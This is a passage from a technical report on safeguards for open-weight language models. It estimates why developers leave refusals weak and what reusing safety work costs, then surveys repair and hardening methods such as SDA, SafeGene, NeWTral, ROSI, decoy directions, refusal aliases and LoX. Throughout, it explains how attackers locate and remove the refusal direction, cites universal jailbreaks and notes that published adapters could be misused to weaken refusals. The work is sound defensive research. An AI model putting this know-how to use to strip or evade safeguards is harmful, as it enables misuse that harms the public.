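Cost is the least convincing of these explanations in Z.ai's case. CAISI puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million. By the previous section's very rough estimate, a year of safety work would take about $1.86 million of staff time, less than 2% of that revenue. A growing company has other uses for its money, but Z.ai was already expanding its post-training and could have added safety examples at little extra cost.

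Lack of time is more plausible, given that only three days passed between GLM-5.2's launch to subscribers and the release of its weights. CAISI could test this by repeating its ten tasks on GLM-5.3. If haste was the main problem, the additional two weeks should have made GLM-5.3 more likely to refuse the kind of exploit tasks that GLM-5.2 accepted. But an improvement could also mean that Z.ai had started to care more about the problem, since it chose to take the extra time.

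Z.ai's priorities could also explain why GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious requests and resists hijacking, yet helps to build attacks. Customers benefit directly from protection against hijacking. Many also want help with security work, and Z.ai promotes its models to defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. Z.ai may therefore have deliberately left out some of the safeguards that SaferAI and CAISI found missing.

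Regulation may have a similar effect. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford notes that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. This gives Chinese developers a reason to work first on refusals about politics and social stability, though we can't tell from this what any particular company decided.

Developers know that users can remove safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not control how people modified GLM-5.3, and Thinking Machines advises companies to add their own filters instead of relying on Inkling's refusals alone. Still, the StrongREJECT scores suggest that developers do teach refusals, which they would have little reason to do if they thought removable safeguards were worthless. A developer could also decide that plain refusals are worth teaching but not worth making robust, which would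 fit DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores.

The same weakness appears in closed models, whose users can't alter the weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower on the adversarial FORTRESS prompts than four of the six open models. The Next Web reported that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Developers may simply find it hard to train robust refusals without making a model too strict. Claude Fable 5 had the highest adversarial score in the table but did badly on the harmless prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on both, so the trade-off can be avoided.

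The evidence therefore counts against the idea that developers skip refusal training to save money. It doesn't show whether they are rushing, have other priorities, or doubt the value of safeguards that users can remove, because any of these could lead a developer to teach only plain refusals. Comparing a developer's hosted service with its downloadable weights would help. A developer that doubts only removable safeguards should still protect its hosted service well, whereas one that cares little about misuse would probably leave both weak. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 doesn't allow this comparison because it covered only the downloaded weights.

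## Can safety work done once be reused on other checkpoints?

Developers can reuse safety data and text filters for any new model they train. For finished models, researchers have built tools that restore refusals, but each tool works only on derivatives of one base model. These tools made public derivatives safer on average but a few worse, so someone still has to test every modified model.

### The cost per checkpoint

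Suppose that preparing a reusable safeguard costs F, fitting it to one checkpoint costs c, and n checkpoints use it. The cost per checkpoint is then:

F/n + c

If F is $10,000 and c is $20, a developer that uses the safeguard on five releases pays $2,020 for each. A platform that uses it on all 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B pays about $23 for each. Adding more checkpoints cannot bring the cost per checkpoint below c.

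Reuse must also be cheaper than redoing the safety work for each checkpoint. If redoing it costs r per checkpoint, reuse becomes cheaper once the number of checkpoints, n, exceeds F/(r − c). With r at $220, the safeguard above breaks even at 50 checkpoints. A developer of flagship models may never produce that many, while a popular small model can have more than 50 within weeks.

Testing belongs in c, so a tool that takes seconds to attach can still have a high c.

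### Safety data and pretraining filters

Safety examples are the easiest thing to reuse, because they are only text. For example, Microsoft used Tülu 3's safety examples to retrain DeepSeek-R1. But this saves only the work of writing the examples, and developers still have to train and test each checkpoint.

Filters that remove dangerous text before pretraining are reusable too, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents them as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. They also need little compute. A classifier with m parameters uses about 2m operations per token, while training a model with N parameters uses about 6N, so filtering adds roughly m/(3N) to pretraining compute. That is 0.1% for a classifier with 100 million parameters and a model with 32 billion. Running such a classifier on the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3 would take about 2,600 A100-hours, or $5,200 at $2 an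 hour, compared with $2.3 million for the 32-billion-parameter base model.

This estimate leaves out the human work of deciding what counts as dangerous, labelling examples and checking whether the filter removes harmless text. The filter also has to recognise the same facts in different forms. *Deep Ignorance* contains prompts for turning a scientific document into a lecture or a multiple-choice exam, and a filter built only for research papers could miss both.

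A developer can reuse a data filter on its next model's training data, as OpenAI did when it applied GPT-4o's filters to gpt-oss. Every update and derivative of the filtered base model then starts without the removed knowledge, with no further work. However, someone can restore the knowledge by training the model on it.

Filtering pretraining data can't help a finished model, because what the model learned from a document is spread across its weights, and deleting the document afterwards doesn't change them. The developer would have to pretrain again. Completely new base models appear only about once a year, so it may be months before a better filter can be used.

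### Carrying training from one version to the next

When a developer updates a base model, it may be able to copy over the effect of the old post-training with simple arithmetic. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) subtracts the old base model's weights from those of the old chat model and adds the difference to the new base:

new chat model = new base + (old chat model − old base)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the old base and 0.53 in the old chat model, so post-training raised it by 0.03. If the same weight is 0.48 in the new base, the method adds 0.03 to get 0.51. It repeats this for every weight and does no training. Even for a trillion-parameter model, copying the files would take longer than the arithmetic.

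The paper tested this on Llama models with 70 billion parameters by adding the difference in weights between the chat and base versions of Llama 3 to the base version of Llama 3.1. On average, the resulting model achieved about 95% of the performance of Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model.

That average is weak evidence about safety, because a model that kept all its ability on nine tests but lost half its refusals on a tenth would also average 95%. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) likewise emphasises performance, including in languages other than English. Neither paper's main result shows how many refusals remain after the transfer to a new base model.

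The closest safety measurement comes from RESTA, a method that takes the weight difference between the original chat model and a copy with weakened safety, then adds it to derivatives of the same base. Han and Takahashi applied it to eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and found that their average safety score rose from 50.9 to 56.7 out of 100. The models also accepted slightly more harmless requests. So a weight difference can transfer some safety, at least between models with the same base. This doesn't show that it would work from an old base to a new one, because further pretraining can change how the new base uses the same weights.

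*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* found that transfer works best when the two versions are linearly connected, meaning that a model keeps working as its weights move in a straight line from one version to the other. This is more likely if the developer made the second version by continuing to train the first. The method could therefore suit an update such as Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot probably made by training K2 further. It could not work for Kimi K3, because K3 has a new architecture and its weights do not match K2's.

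The same paper suggests using the result as a starting point for more training. This may be the more sensible use for safety, since a short round of refusal training could restore refusals lost in the arithmetic. The developer would then avoid part of a training run but still need to do all the testing.

### How Safety Direction Adapter works

Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) is a tool for derivative models whose refusals have weakened. Han and Takahashi make one small adapter from the original chat model and attach it to other people's fine-tunes of that model.

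SDA relies on activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes each token. Harmful prompts tend to produce different activations from harmless ones, and the direction of that difference helps determine whether the model refuses.

Han and Takahashi first extract this direction. They run about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts through the original chat model and record each layer's activation at the last token before the answer. They then subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to a length of 1.

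Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the harmful average is (3, 5) and the harmless average is (0, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

The second step turns the direction into a change to the weights:

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

Here W is a weight matrix in the original model and v is the direction. The term vᵀW measures how far the matrix already pushes activations along v, and the adapter adds a fraction λ of that push. Han and Takahashi mostly report results with λ at 0.2 for small models and 0.4 for larger ones.

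Suppose the original matrix outputs (2, 1) for some input. The output's component along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, so with λ at 0.2 the adapter adds 0.4. If fine-tuning has reduced this component to 1.7 in a derivative model, the adapter raises it to 2.1, slightly above the original 2.0.

The last step is to add the stored change when loading a derivative. The same file fits every derivative with the same architecture and base, and a deployer can remove it. Extracting the directions for a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters takes one to two minutes on a single V100, an Nvidia processor older than the A100. F is close to zero in the formula for reuse.

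### What the audit of public fine-tunes found

Han and Takahashi tested 14 small checkpoints, nine in a Llama-3.2-1B group and five in a Qwen3-1.7B group. They used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, about 60% to extract directions and the rest to score the models. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The rows for derivatives are averages over eight Llama and four Qwen checkpoints.

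| Models | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests accepted | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original chat model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Llama derivatives | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Llama derivatives with SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen, original chat model | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen derivatives | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
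| Qwen derivatives with SDA | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |

On average, the eight Llama derivatives scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the original chat model, and SDA added 8.5 points, which raised them above it. The 4.9-point average overstates the loss from ordinary fine-tuning, because one of the eight is the Llama base model, which never had the chat model's safety training and scored 17.5 points below it. Without the base model, the average loss is 3.1 points. One fine-tune, Vikhr, scored 6.2 points higher than the original chat model.

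The Qwen derivatives had a different fault. They were about as safe as the original model on average, but they accepted only 26.3% of harmless requests, while the original accepted 46.4%. SDA strengthens refusals, so it could not fix this, and it lowered the figure to 24.4%. Another version of the method, which used a single direction at full strength, raised the score for cyber misuse by 26.8 points, but it left the Qwen derivatives accepting only 4.6% of harmless requests and cut their general ability score from 22.0 to 9.2.

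Averages also hide models that got worse overall. With SDA, three of the Llama fine-tunes lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points on the average of the four scores. Han and Takahashi reversed this loss for Vikhr by using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts in the extraction step, changing its result from −1.8 to +0.5. The same change helped a Qwen fine-tune overall but reduced its safety gain from 4.6 points to 1.6. Choosing the prompts separately for each derivative might give better results, but it would raise c and remove much of the benefit of reuse.

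Results on larger models were weaker. For four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, safety rose 1.3 points and acceptance of harmless requests fell 4.4 points. For four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose 5.6 points, but acceptance of harmless requests fell 7.6 points and the overall average fell slightly.

All these figures are noisy because they depend on the judgements of three AI models, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. When Han and Takahashi relied on one judge at a time, some average safety gains turned into losses, so they treat the sizes of the changes as rough indications. The same noise affects the comparison between methods on the Llama derivatives. SDA and RESTA both raised the overall average by 2.3 points, while a third method, SafetyLock, lowered it by 2.4 because it made the models refuse many more harmless requests.

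Han and Takahashi tested SDA on fixed prompts, and they don't claim that it withstands attackers who adapt to it or who can change the weights. SDA therefore restores refusals that a derivative has lost, without making them harder to remove. An attacker could even misuse a published adapter to weaken refusals. Han and Takahashi plan to review this risk before releasing theirs.

### What SafeGene and NeWTral need

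*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) requires more preparation and then adjusts its adapter to each derivative. The method starts with an aligned model and a copy with deliberately weakened safety. It trains an adapter on 3,000 safety examples to make the weakened copy respond like the aligned model again. It keeps the adapter only in the 70% of layers that react most strongly to harmful prompts compared with harmless ones.

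For each derivative, SafeGene needs another 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples. It uses them to train one number per remaining layer, which sets the adapter's strength in that layer, and keeps the rest of the adapter fixed. A model with 28 layers would need about 20 such numbers.

Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene on models from five families, which they had fine-tuned for four tasks such as classifying news. Fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and SafeGene reduced it to 28.4%. The reduction ranged from 4.4 points for Llama-3-8B to 21.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on the four tasks stayed at about 90%. Wang and colleagues say deployers should also check for over-refusal, which these results don't cover.

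Most of the benefit came from the reusable part. On one test with Qwen2.5-7B, SafeGene reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 34.6%. Leaving every layer at its original strength, which requires no new examples, still reduced it to about 36%. A platform with thousands of derivatives could reasonably skip adjusting the layers and accept slightly weaker results.

The results here also depend on the choice of judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was about 43% according to the main judge, but only 3.3% according to a second judge (80 successful attacks in a sample of 2,400). SafeGene helped by both measures, reducing the second judge's count to 11, but the two judges would give very different answers about whether a model is safe enough to publish.

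NeWTral addresses a harder case, in which someone downloads an adapter without knowing what data its maker trained it on. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, train a network that translates an unsafe adapter into a safer one. They first make pairs of adapters, training both adapters in a pair on the same subject, such as medicine or law, but only one on safety examples as well. The network learns from about 64 pairs how safety training changes an adapter's weights.

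A user of the finished translator needs no data and does no training. In Arazzi and colleagues' own tests on seven base models, NeWTral reduced the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%. By their similarity measure, answers to harmless questions kept about 88% of the original adapters' content and style. When they left a subject out of the translator's training, the attack success rate rose by only 0.7 to 6.7 points on one of their measures.

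NeWTral did much worse on third-party adapters. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 from Hugging Face, including some published specifically to remove refusals. The share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved and two got worse, by 4 and 6 points. Across 1,000 prompts, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe and 61 from safe to harmful.

The table lists what each method needs. The results come from different models, prompts and judges, so they don't show which method is best.

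| Method | Preparation for each base | Needed for each derivative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDA | About 6,000 prompts and the original chat model | No data or training | Safety score of Llama derivatives rose from 50.9 to 59.3 |
| SafeGene | 3,000 safety examples, an aligned model and a weakened copy | 128 examples and brief training | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 28.4% |
| NeWTral | About 64 pairs of adapters and a trained translator | No data or training | Attack success fell from about 70% to 13%; harmful answers from public adapters fell from 49.2% to 34.9% |

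NeWTral also saves less time than might be expected of a method that needs no training for each new adapter. Translating one adapter for Qwen2.5-7B took 565 seconds, while training a new one with a safety term took 1,033. Making 64 pairs of adapters to train the translator would take almost 26 hours if the two adapters in each pair took 414 and 1,033 seconds, the training times for two similar methods. At a saving of 468 seconds per adapter, NeWTral would break even after about 200 adapters, not counting the time to train the translator. Arazzi and colleagues report that training time grows with model size but translation time does not, so the saving should be larger for bigger models.

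The stronger argument for NeWTral is that someone without the maker's data may be unable to retrain the adapter. The maker has little reason to leave safety to a later repair, because adapters trained with safety examples from the start had an attack success rate of 1.4%, compared with 13% for those repaired with NeWTral.

Arazzi and colleagues also question whether one fixed correction can repair every adapter. They compared the directions of the weight changes that made adapters for different subjects safe, and found an average similarity of 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This seems to count against SDA and SafeGene, which both reuse a fixed change, though their task may be easier for a fixed correction. SDA and SafeGene mostly strengthen refusals that a derivative has inherited, whereas Arazzi and colleagues used base models that had never learned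 to refuse, so each adapter had to supply all the refusals.

### Where reuse stops

None of the three tools works on a new architecture, because the stored changes no longer match the model's weights. A smaller redesign, such as GLM-5.4's repeated layers, could change an adapter's effect even when the stored changes still match.

Someone has to prepare these tools again for each new base model. Preparing SDA takes minutes, but its direction comes from a chat model that the developer must first train to refuse well. SafeGene also needs an aligned model to copy, and NeWTral needs new pairs of adapters. These tools can reuse one round of safety training across many derivatives, but they can't replace the first round on each new base.

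Safety work is harder to reuse, even among models built on the same base, when their fine-tuning is unknown. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary questions with answers written by people, and it became much more willing to fulfil harmful requests. The increase was far smaller when they used the same questions with answers the model had written itself. The amount of safety repair a derivative needs therefore depends on data that its maker may never publish.

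Inspecting the weights and activations doesn't solve this. Han and Takahashi compared each fine-tune's refusal direction with that of its original chat model. In the Llama group, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 but did not predict how much SDA would help. A Llama fine-tune with low similarity gained 6.5 points overall, while a Qwen fine-tune with almost perfect similarity gained 0.1.

Even knowing exactly how a checkpoint was fine-tuned would not be enough to predict its safety. Fraser and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another 82%. A deployer who tested only the first copy would underestimate the risk of the second.

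People can at least reuse the tests. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, which runs several kinds of repair through the same safety and capability tests. Patching a finished model takes seconds but needs reference checkpoints, such as the original aligned model, while repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint takes hours and needs the original data. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a higher refusal rate as proof of safety.

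Sharing a test saves others the work of designing it, but someone still has to run it on every derivative. An adapter takes minutes to make, but repeating Han and Takahashi's comparison for one derivative would require about 5,000 answers without the adapter and 5,000 with it. Three judges would then label each answer, producing about 30,000 labels. Testing all 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B this way would require about 100 million labels.

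## How can a finished checkpoint be hardened without retraining it?

Anyone with a copy of a finished model can strengthen or protect its refusals by editing some of its weights directly. The most thoroughly tested tool takes about two minutes per edit on a model with 8 billion parameters. Muhamed and colleagues report that a single run is 30 to 450 times faster than trained defences, but finding good settings takes between ten minutes and an hour, so the overall speedup can be as little as a tenth of that.

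Most of these tools start from the refusal direction, measured much as it is for Safety Direction Adapter (SDA). An attacker who has the weights can try to find and remove this direction, so a tool can strengthen the refusal signal or make it harder to find.

### Strengthening the refusal signal

Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI) makes the signal stronger. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, present it as a single permanent edit that needs no training. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. ROSI changes the weight matrices that produce these outputs so that each one also pushes the stream towards refusal:

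W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here W is the original matrix, ŝ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, w̄ is the average of W's rows, and α sets how strongly ROSI adds the refusal direction. Multiplying w̄ᵀ by an input gives the average of the numbers in W's output. If the output is (3, 1), that average is 2. With α = 0.1 and ŝ = (0.6, 0.8), ROSI adds 0.1 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16), and the output becomes (3.12, 1.16).

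ROSI's push depends on the average output, not directly on how harmful the prompt is, so its user has to choose the direction carefully to avoid refusals of harmless requests. SDA instead amplifies whatever push towards refusal the matrix already gives. To choose ROSI's direction, Abu Shairah and colleagues computed candidates from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. On a separate set of prompts, they then found the layer whose direction produced the most refusals of harmful requests while keeping the change in the model's predictions on harmless ones below a fixed limit. This worked less well on the smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which answered 98.6% of harmless requests before the edit and 91.4% afterwards.

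ROSI needs an extra step for "uncensored" models, whose makers have trained them to answer everything. Such a model may respond to harmful and harmless prompts so similarly that the difference between them no longer represents refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues temporarily added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, measured the direction, made the edit and then removed the instruction. One uncensored Qwen derivative refused 50% of harmful requests before the edit and 86% after it. Without the temporary instruction, the edit lowered its refusal rate to 33.6%. Three of the four uncensored models they tested got worse in this way, so applying ROSI automatically to unfamiliar derivatives could weaken some of them.

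The edit also leaves refusal easy to find. Everything ROSI adds lies along the direction ŝ, so an attacker who removes that direction also removes what ROSI added. Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend using ROSI alongside other safeguards.

### Adding a decoy

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), by Muhamed and colleagues, tries to make refusal harder to locate. It adds a larger signal that appears on the same harmful prompts as the refusal signal but points in a different direction. An attack that searches for the refusal direction should then find mostly the decoy and remove that instead.

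DDO stores the decoy in neurons, the thousands of small units that make up part of each layer. In the models that Muhamed and colleagues edited, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming activation, using a separate list of weights for each. A smooth function shrinks the first sum if it is negative, and the neuron then multiplies the two together. It adds the result to the residual stream, with a third list of weights setting the direction and strength of what it adds.

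DDO first estimates the refusal direction r in each layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. In each layer chosen for the edit, it then selects the neuron with the smallest output weights, because changing that neuron is likely to do the model little harm. The main version for Llama-3-8B edits one neuron in each of layers 6 to 14, nine in total.

DDO sets both of the neuron's readings to measure the refusal signal. It sets the output to a new direction u, the decoy, which is at right angles to r. The neuron's contribution to the stream becomes:

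decoy = s × g(a) × u, where g(a) = β a² σ(βa)

The number a is the strength of the refusal signal in the incoming activation. The function σ is close to 0 for large negative numbers and close to 1 for large positive ones, so it acts as the switch. The setting β controls how sharply the neuron switches on, and s controls the strength of its output.

For Llama-3-8B, Muhamed and colleagues used a β of 1.30 and an s of 0.46. With those values, a harmful prompt with a refusal signal of 2 produces a decoy of length 2.2. A signal of 4 produces a decoy of length 9.5, more than four times as long, because the formula squares the signal. A harmless prompt with a signal of −2 produces a decoy of length 0.17.

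Suppose refusal contributes 1 unit to the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the decoy contributes 10. The combined difference then points about 6 degrees away from the decoy and 84 degrees away from refusal. Because the decoy direction is at a right angle to the refusal direction, the decoy also doesn't directly add to the refusal signal or cancel it.

Squaring the signal makes the decoy respond unevenly to different prompts. Muhamed and colleagues also tried simpler edits that moved or rotated the refusal signal in the same way for every prompt, but the attack could find it again.

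### Where the decoy goes

Decoys work best in or just before the first layers that matter for refusal. Decoys placed among the layers that produce the refusal can disrupt it. On Gemma-2-9B, decoys in the middle of those layers reduced the share of harmful prompts refused from 93% to 68%, even without an attack. Starting them slightly earlier kept the share at 93%.

To find the important layers, Muhamed and colleagues measured each layer's contribution to refusal with 16 harmful prompts, which requires 512 answers for a 32-layer model. The number of layers with a clear effect varied widely between models. It was 3 of 32 layers in Llama-2-7B and 42 of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B.

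The user also has to choose whether to replace the selected neuron's weights or add the new weights to them. Replacement gives a cleaner decoy but loses whatever the neuron did before. Addition keeps some of the neuron's old behaviour, but the decoy is weaker and the formula above no longer holds exactly. Replacement worked better on Llama-3, Yi and GLM-4, and addition worked better on Gemma-2, Qwen3 and Mistral. Replacement left Gemma-2 unable to write coherent answers.

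Muhamed and colleagues found no simple rule that predicts the better choice, so they tried both on every model. The results need careful checking. In a search for stock refusal phrases, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell from 58% to 3% with replacement and to 18% with addition. Yet the model with added weights complied with only 5.7% of direct harmful requests, down from 40.6%, as rated by three AI judges. It may have declined in unusual words or given answers too poor to count as harmful.

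### Tuning the decoys

Random decoy directions give little protection, so DDO adjusts them by gradient descent, the method used in ordinary training. It calculates how a small change in each decoy would affect a total penalty, changes the decoys to reduce the penalty, and repeats. The model's other weights stay fixed. For Llama-3-8B, DDO tunes nine directions of 4,096 numbers each, or about 37,000 numbers in a model with 8 billion.

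The total penalty, or loss, has four parts:

loss = refusal loss + retention loss + λ × confusion loss + first-word loss

The refusal loss rises as the model becomes less likely to refuse the harmful prompts. The retention loss rises as the edited model's predictions on harmless prompts differ more from the original model's.

To compute the confusion loss, DDO simulates an attempt to locate and remove refusal from the current version of the model at each step, then compares the model's predictions before and after. The loss is small if the predictions change little, which pushes the decoys towards directions that the attack will find and remove harmlessly. The weight of the confusion loss, λ, ranged from 0.5 to 1.79 across the models, while the other three parts of the loss always had a weight of 1.

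Without the first-word loss, the edited model can satisfy the other losses by starting with "Sure" and refusing later in the same sentence. This is risky because a model that begins by agreeing may go on to comply. The loss is the amount by which the highest score among openings such as "Sure" exceeds the highest among openings such as "Sorry", or 0 if it doesn't exceed it. For example, if the agreement scores 6, the loss is 2 when the refusal scores 4 and 0 when the refusal scores 7.

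Tuning the decoys accounts for most of the protection on Llama-3-8B. With random decoys, attacks succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the full method. Leaving out either the confusion loss or the first-word loss raised the success rate above 40%.

After each tuning step, DDO makes the decoys perpendicular to r again and resets their length to 1. When tuning ends, it writes them into the model's weights. The finished model has the same number of layers and neurons as before, so it runs at the same speed and needs no special software.

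Some edited models refuse too many harmless requests. An optional repair called orthogonal debiasing estimates a direction from harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses, then makes the weights less sensitive to that direction. With this repair, Llama-3-8B answered 99.2% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, up from 91.6%.

### What the overlap bound guarantees

Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of the refusal signal an attack can find. If the attack removes k directions, then:

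overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σₖ(A) − ρ)

The overlap is 0 if the removed directions are all at right angles to refusal, and 1 if they share a direction with it. The matrix A records how strongly each decoy responds to each prompt, and σₖ(A) is the strength of its k-th strongest independent pattern. ρ is the total strength of the rest of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and ρ_R is the strength of the refusal signal within that remainder.

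The rest of the difference can weaken the k-th decoy pattern by at most ρ, so every direction that the attack selects has a strength of at least σₖ(A) − ρ. At most ρ_R of that strength can come from refusal, so dividing ρ_R by σₖ(A) − ρ gives the limit. The formula works only if the k-th decoy pattern is stronger than ρ.

The table applies the formula to decoy strengths measured on Llama-3-8B. Muhamed and colleagues don't report ρ or ρ_R, so the calculation assumes ρ = 2 and ρ_R = 1. In the version with varied readings, four neurons per layer each measure a slightly different mixture of refusal and a random direction.

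| Decoys per layer | Directions removed | Strength of the k-th pattern | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 158.8 | 1 / 156.8 = 0.006 |
| One | 2 | 0.17 | No guarantee |
| Four with varied readings | 1 | 82.6 | 1 / 80.6 = 0.012 |
| Four with varied readings | 2 | 5.59 | 1 / 3.59 = 0.28 |
| Four with varied readings | 3 | 1.55 | No guarantee |

A single decoy gives the strongest guarantee against removing one direction but none against removing two. Varied readings give some protection against removing a second direction but weaken the first pattern. Muhamed and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable if the decoys' total strength is limited. If the limit is B, the k-th pattern can have a strength of at most B/√k, so a limit of 100 allows one pattern of strength 100 or four of strength 50.

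The guarantee depends on conditions that a real model meets only approximately. The proof assumes that the decoys are at right angles to everything that carries refusal, but DDO enforces this for only one estimated direction per layer. The proof also covers a single attempt to locate refusal, not an attacker who adapts to the result of the first attempt. A small overlap doesn't by itself imply a low attack success rate, so Muhamed and colleagues assume that harmful answers increase at most in proportion to the overlap.

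### Replacing the refusal signal

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the refusal signal with random ones and adjusts the rest of the model to respond to them, rather than adding a decoy beside the original signal.

The method first finds the main directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in the output of each relevant matrix. It then changes the matrix so that any output along one of these directions comes out along a random alias:

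W′ = W + (A − R)ᵀ R W

R holds the original directions, and A holds the aliases. If the original direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the output is (3, 4), the output contains 5 units of refusal signal. With an alias of (1.2, −0.9), the new output is 5 × (1.2, −0.9) = (6, −4.5). Any part of an output perpendicular to the original direction stays the same.

Later layers would process this new signal incorrectly, so Truong corrects the matrices that receive it. He runs the same prompts through the original and edited models, records the inputs to each matrix, and calculates the small correction that best restores that matrix's original output. This takes matrix arithmetic but no gradient descent.

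The method starts with 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. Truong keeps only the harmful prompts the model refuses and the harmless ones it answers, which gives a clearer refusal signal. A search program then chooses the layers, the size of the random aliases, the number of directions to replace and the size of the later corrections. It scores each combination on the refusals that survive an attack and on the model's general ability.

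On Llama-3-8B, the search selected one direction per matrix to replace, and the model's score on school maths problems fell only from 70.2% to 68.8%. On Gemma-2-9B, it selected four, and the score fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong attributes the larger loss to the larger edit. No one has compared DDO and Refusal Aliases directly.

### Weakening the weights behind an unwanted behaviour

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a method that does not use the refusal direction. It targets instructions to lie and to write sexist answers. For lying, they made two versions of each of 25 general-knowledge questions, one with an instruction to answer falsely and one with an instruction to answer truthfully. They ran both versions through the model and measured how active each input channel was. A channel is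 one position in the list of numbers that a weight matrix receives.

Each channel gets a contrast score:

contrast = 0.27 × activity under lying − 0.73 × activity under honesty

A channel needs roughly 2.7 times as much activity under lying as under honesty to get a positive score. Activities of 6 under lying and 1.5 under honesty give a score of about 0.53, while activities of 3 and 1.5 give about −0.29. The method multiplies each channel's score by the size of each weight attached to it, then selects the top 4% of weights in every matrix. It can weaken these weights, set them to zero or reverse their sign. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, 4% is about 280 million weights, compared with about 110,000 in DDO's nine neurons.

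The method needs more data than the 25 questions. For the lying edit, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used half of the test questions to choose among five sets of prompts and six editing strengths for each model, and the other half for the final scores. That means testing up to 30 combinations per model, although no single edit requires training.

The method has so far addressed different problems from the other tools. It reduced the average share of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%, but this is weak evidence of whether it would stop someone from removing refusals. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used separate prompts and a separate selection of weights for each behaviour, so protecting refusals in the same way would start with a new set of paired prompts.

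### Extending the effect of alignment

Perin and colleagues proposed LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, in 2025 to preserve a model's refusals when someone later fine-tunes it. Abu Shairah and colleagues list it among defences that need no training. LoX subtracts the weights before safety alignment from the weights after it, keeps the strongest patterns in the difference, and adds them to the aligned model again:

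new weights = aligned weights + α × strongest patterns in (aligned weights − earlier weights)

Suppose that alignment raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and that the whole change belongs to those strongest patterns. With α at 1, LoX raises the weight by another 0.03, to 0.56.

The edit needs only these two sets of weights, with no prompts or gradients. But someone still has to choose α and the number of patterns to keep, and can judge those choices only by testing the edited model.

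Getting the right earlier checkpoint may be harder. Outsiders can use LoX only if the developer has published that checkpoint. The two checkpoints should also differ mainly in safety training. The difference between a base model and a finished chat model includes changes from maths, coding and conversation training, so LoX could strengthen some of those too.

### Data, gradients and the original model

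The five tools need different things, and "training-free" describes some better than others. The table leaves out final testing, which all of them need.

| Tool | Prompts for the edit | Gradient steps | Comparison model | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSI | 50 harmful, 50 harmless, plus a validation set | None | Original model | Layer and strength |
| DDO | 128 harmful, 128 harmless | Yes, for the decoys | Original model | Six settings, and replacement or addition |
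| Refusal Aliases | 400 harmful, 400 harmless before filtering | None | Original model | Layers, alias size, number of directions, size of corrections |
| Contrast-based editing, for lying | 25 paired questions, plus validation questions | None | Original model | Prompt set and strength |
| LoX | None | None | Model before alignment | Number of patterns and strength |

DDO adjusts the decoys by gradient descent on its 256 prompts, going through them one to three times. In everyday terms, that is training on a small dataset, though it changes only a tiny part of the model. Muhamed and colleagues say that DDO uses no training data, which is true in the sense that nobody has to assemble a safety dataset or write model answers. A standard run of Circuit Breakers, the quickest trained defence in their comparison, uses 2,400 examples, about nine times as many as DDO.

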